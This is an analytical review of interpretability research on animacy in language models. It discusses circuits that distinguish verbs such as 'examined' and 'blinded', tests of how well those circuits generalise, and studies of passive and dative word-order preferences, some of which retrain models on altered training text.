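The last two columns of the table come from the reverse experiment. The researchers ran the full model on the "examined" sentence but replaced the values of 20 connections with those from the "blinded" sentence. Replacing the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. Replacing other sets of 20 from the top 200 lowered it much less. When the researchers searched again without the top 20, they found no other circuit that could perform the task.

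This apparent small core mechanism for animacy may be only the place where the verb enters the model. The two sentences differ in a single word, so any difference in how the model processes them starts from that word's embedding. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the embeddings to the small network in the first layer. Replacing what it carries gives much of the model the wrong verb, which should change any prediction that depends on the verb. This would also explain why the new search failed, since later components cannot recover a difference that never reaches them.

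The study's controls compare these 20 connections with other connections, but not animacy with other distinctions. A researcher could take two verbs that both suggest people, such as "treated" and "arrested", and score medical words against police words. If the same 20 connections ranked highest, they would carry information about the verb in general, not only about animacy.

### New sentences and new words

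Punzo and colleagues tested whether the circuits work outside the sentences used to find them. They took 1,000 sentence beginnings, such as "Amanda was respected by some", from BLiMP, a standard grammar test. Separately, they replaced the two lists of nouns with about 100 names of people and 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. Finally, they changed both the beginnings and the nouns. The table gives the share of correct preferences.

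| Model | New sentences: full model, circuit | New words: circuit | Both new: full model, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85%, 95% | 69% | 86%, 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89%, 91% | 89% | 94%, 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92%, 70% | 83% | 84%, 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84%, 33% | 79% | 94%, 52% |

(The full models score 100% on the new words because the researchers again kept only the pairs they passed.)

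The circuits worked fairly well when only one thing changed, except for Qwen's on the new sentences. When both changed, the circuits failed, although the full models still did well. The researchers conclude that each circuit captures part of how the model handles animacy and that other parts of the model handle the rest. They suggest that Qwen's circuit may transfer badly because it is so small, but this is doubtful because it has more than twice as many connections as Gemma's.

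The results for the BLiMP sentences are hard to interpret because the right answer is always a person. A circuit would score 100% if it favoured people after every verb and 0% if it always favoured things. GPT-2's circuit scored 95% with the nouns, better than the full model, and 5% with the names, far below chance. It seems to have favoured people with the nouns and things with the names. This could happen if changing the words shifted all the scores by a similar amount, even if the circuit still distinguished the verbs well.

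Detecting that would require BLiMP-style sentences with a second verb that suggests a thing. Computing faithfulness by the formula above also requires such pairs. The values the paper lists for these two tests match those of the original circuits on the original sentences to two decimal places, so they are no evidence of transfer.

The test with new words and the original sentences is more informative because it keeps the pairs. In this test, the circuits recovered between 53% and 91% of the full effect. When the researchers searched for new circuits using the names, 1,272 of the 1,358 connections in Llama's new circuit were already in the original one. So the models reuse much of the same circuitry for "farmer" and for a personal name. The test is still imperfect because the names of "things" include organisations, which can inspect a bridge or review a file.

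### What is already in the verb

Punzo and colleagues took each verb's activation before the first layer and plotted it along the two directions in which these activations vary most. In all four models, the verbs that suggest people were clearly separate from those that suggest things.

At this point, the activation is little more than the verb's embedding, which is the same in every sentence. The separation therefore reflects something the model learned about the word "examined", much as word2vec learned about "nurse" from the words around it, and can't depend on who the victim is or what has happened. This fits an account based on verb habits, in which the model has learned what usually follows "examined by the" and needs no information about whether any particular thing is alive.

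The separation may also not reflect animacy. The verbs for inanimate causes include "crushed", "trapped", "shattered", "flooded" and "corrupted", while those for people include "rescued", "inspected", "reviewed" and "translated", so the plot could be separating damage from skilled work. Testing "murdered" and "warmed" would help distinguish the two explanations. If the direction represents damage, "murdered" should fall with "flooded" and "warmed" with "examined". If it represents the kind of agent, the two verbs should swap places.

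The first layer's small network is among the most important components, but it has little direct effect on the score. The largest direct effects come mostly from small networks in later layers. Attention patterns hardly differ between the two sentences, so attention seems to pass along information about the verb without responding to what kind of verb it is. This transfer is easiest to see in Llama, where "by" attends to the verb in early layers and "the" attends to "by" in later ones. The small networks in late layers then turn that information into a preference over hundreds of nouns.

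### Habits with single nouns or with a class

The score is an average over hundreds of nouns, so a high score does not by itself show that the model treats those nouns as a category. If a verb raised the logits of 45 people words by 10 and left the other 405 unchanged, the average would rise by 1, just as it would if all 450 had risen by 1. The verb "examined" might favour "doctor", "inspector" and a few dozen similar words without favouring "farmer". Repeating the analysis with only nouns that rarely or never follow the verb in the training text would show whether the preference extends to the whole class.

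*Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) describes another approach, which is to teach the model invented verbs. The researchers briefly train BERT on sentences that combine each verb with some nouns from one class, then measure the verb's probability with the remaining nouns. If the model has learned a pattern for the class, the verb should be more probable with unseen nouns from that class than with nouns from another.

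*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) compares the nouns a model predicts after different verbs at early stages of training. Verbs like "give" and verbs of motion both take "to", but "to" introduces a recipient after the first kind and a place after the second. If the predictions for all verbs of one kind change together early on, the model is learning a class of nouns before it learns which nouns follow each verb. The paper argues that this kind of abstraction drives learning in language models.

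A model that linked "examined" to people in general would have to group nouns by something close to animacy, but this would still be knowledge about kinds of things. The sentences stop before the agent appears, so no activation in them belongs to an animate agent. The only participant they mention, the victim, is the same in both versions. The circuit predicts the next word. Punzo and colleagues say that their setting doesn't show whether the same computation handles personified agents, such as the peanut in love.

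### Persons, not living things

"Animate" in this study means human. Animals are on neither list, so if a model predicted "dog" after "The boy was bitten by the", the answer wouldn't count for or against it. Punzo and colleagues chose words for people to contrast people acting deliberately with inanimate causes.

The circuits could therefore distinguish humans from everything else, words for jobs and social roles from other nouns, or agents from causes. Models do seem to associate agents with animacy. *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) applied classifiers to multilingual BERT to sort nouns into agents and objects. Animacy was associated with a 16% increase in the probability of the label "agent", even after controlling for the noun's actual role. Adding animals to the test would separate some of these possibilities. If the circuits made "dog" and "wolf" more likely after "bitten" and "chased", they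 would not be specific to humans.

### Choosing between active and passive

So far the verb has determined what kind of noun to expect. The noun can also affect whether the verb is active or passive, because speakers tend to make an animate noun the subject. English speakers usually say "the man who's being punched by the woman" and seldom "the man that the woman is punching". When a sandbag is being punched instead of a man, both versions are common.

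According to Punzo and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Animacy Effects on Structure Choice in GPT-2* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2026) identified attention heads in GPT-2 small that mediate the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive. This is compatible with the small role of attention heads in the circuits for "examined" and "blinded". To choose a verb form, a model has to bring information forward from an earlier noun, which only attention can do. But a head could pass on either the specific noun, such as "man", or just the fact that it is animate. To test which one the heads pass on, a researcher could replace what they carry from "man" with what they carry from another animate noun and check whether the preference for the passive stays the same.

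In *Beyond Binary Animacy*, their earlier study of the same choice, Li, Cong and Francis compared people, models and training text. They had five English speakers describe pictures in which the one acting and the one acted on could each be animate or inanimate. They then gave four models active and passive versions of 384 sentences and counted the version with the lower average surprisal as the model's choice. Across the four conditions, DistilGPT-2's passive rates correlated with the speakers' at 0.98, and GPT-Neo's at −0.66.

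Asking the models directly gave different results. DistilGPT-2 explained only about 12% of the variation in the human rates, compared with 96% before. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the active version almost every time. However, the instructions always listed the passive as option 1 and the active as option 2, so an apparent preference for one structure could be a preference for an option number.

### Does the training text explain it?

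Li, Cong and Francis checked whether the models were simply copying the frequencies in their training text. They searched over 8,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and found relevant clauses in 1.34% of them. The percentages they report correspond to 107 clauses.

| Noun described | One acting | Speakers' passive rate | Clauses in the text | Passive clauses in the text |
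|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate (man) | Animate (woman) | 96% | 5 | 1 |
| Inanimate (sandbag) | Animate (woman) | 63% | 71 | 14 |
| Animate (boy) | Inanimate (balloons) | 95% | 2 | 1 |
| Inanimate (box) | Inanimate (balloons) | 82% | 29 | 15 |

The passive rates in the text explained 12% of the variation in the speakers' rates and 26% of the variation in DistilGPT-2's, but neither result was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that training data alone cannot fully explain the models' sensitivity to animacy, and suggested that some models develop representations of animacy that go beyond that data.

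There are too few data points to support this. Each comparison has only four, one for each row of the table, and with four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 in size to be significant, so even the text's correlation of −0.89 with GPT-Neo was not significant. The first row also has only five clauses, and the third only two. If two more clauses in the first row and one more in the third had been passive, the text would have explained about 73% of the variation in the speakers' rates, so changing three of the 107 clauses would have reversed the apparent conclusion.

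The comparison also counts only one construction, which a larger sample would not fix. Text contains many other signs that animate nouns tend to come first or to be subjects, and a model could learn the preference from those. A mismatch could therefore show at most that models don't copy the frequencies of this construction, not that the training text as a whole fails to explain the preference. The study also didn't examine the models' activations for a representation of animacy.

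### Changing the training text

A stronger method is to change the training text and retrain the model. Leong and Linzen (2026) used it to study how models learn which English verbs are hard to use in the passive. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) applied it to another choice that depends on animacy, between "give the dog a bone" and "give a bone to the dog". English tends to put short phrases and animate nouns first, so both length and animacy affect which version people prefer.

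In one study, researchers trained small models on about 88 million words, using either normal text or one of three altered versions. The altered versions added the alternative word order for every sentence with the construction under study, reversed the order in every such sentence, or removed those sentences entirely. Models that had never seen the construction still preferred to put short phrases first, though less strongly, so they must have learned the preference partly from other sentences. Reversing every example roughly cancelled the preference.

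The results for animacy were less clear. The effect of an animate recipient was 0.065 in the normal model, 0.032 with balanced examples, −0.036 with reversed ones and −0.007 with none. None of these differs significantly from zero, but the effect was significantly lower with balanced or reversed examples than in the normal model. The preference depended mainly on the verb. With an animate recipient, it was for the order in "write me a letter" when the verb was "bring" or "write", and for the order in "leave it to me" when the verb was "leave" or "sell".

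These differences between verbs remained similar in the models trained without the construction. Yao and colleagues leave the reason open, but the result means that a model can acquire a preference tied to a particular verb without seeing that verb in the relevant kind of sentence. Counting examples of the construction would have missed this influence of the training text. The result also fits the separation of "examined" and "blinded" in the embeddings, where much of the apparent sensitivity to animacy is specific to individual verbs.

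The same method would work for the man and the sandbag. Researchers could remove every relative clause of this type from the training text, retrain GPT-2 small, and see whether it still preferred the passive for the man. If it did, they could repeat the test with invented verbs that appeared in the training text only in a few active sentences. If the preference remained, it could not come from patterns learned for particular verbs, though the model might still have learned it from where animate nouns appear in other sentences.
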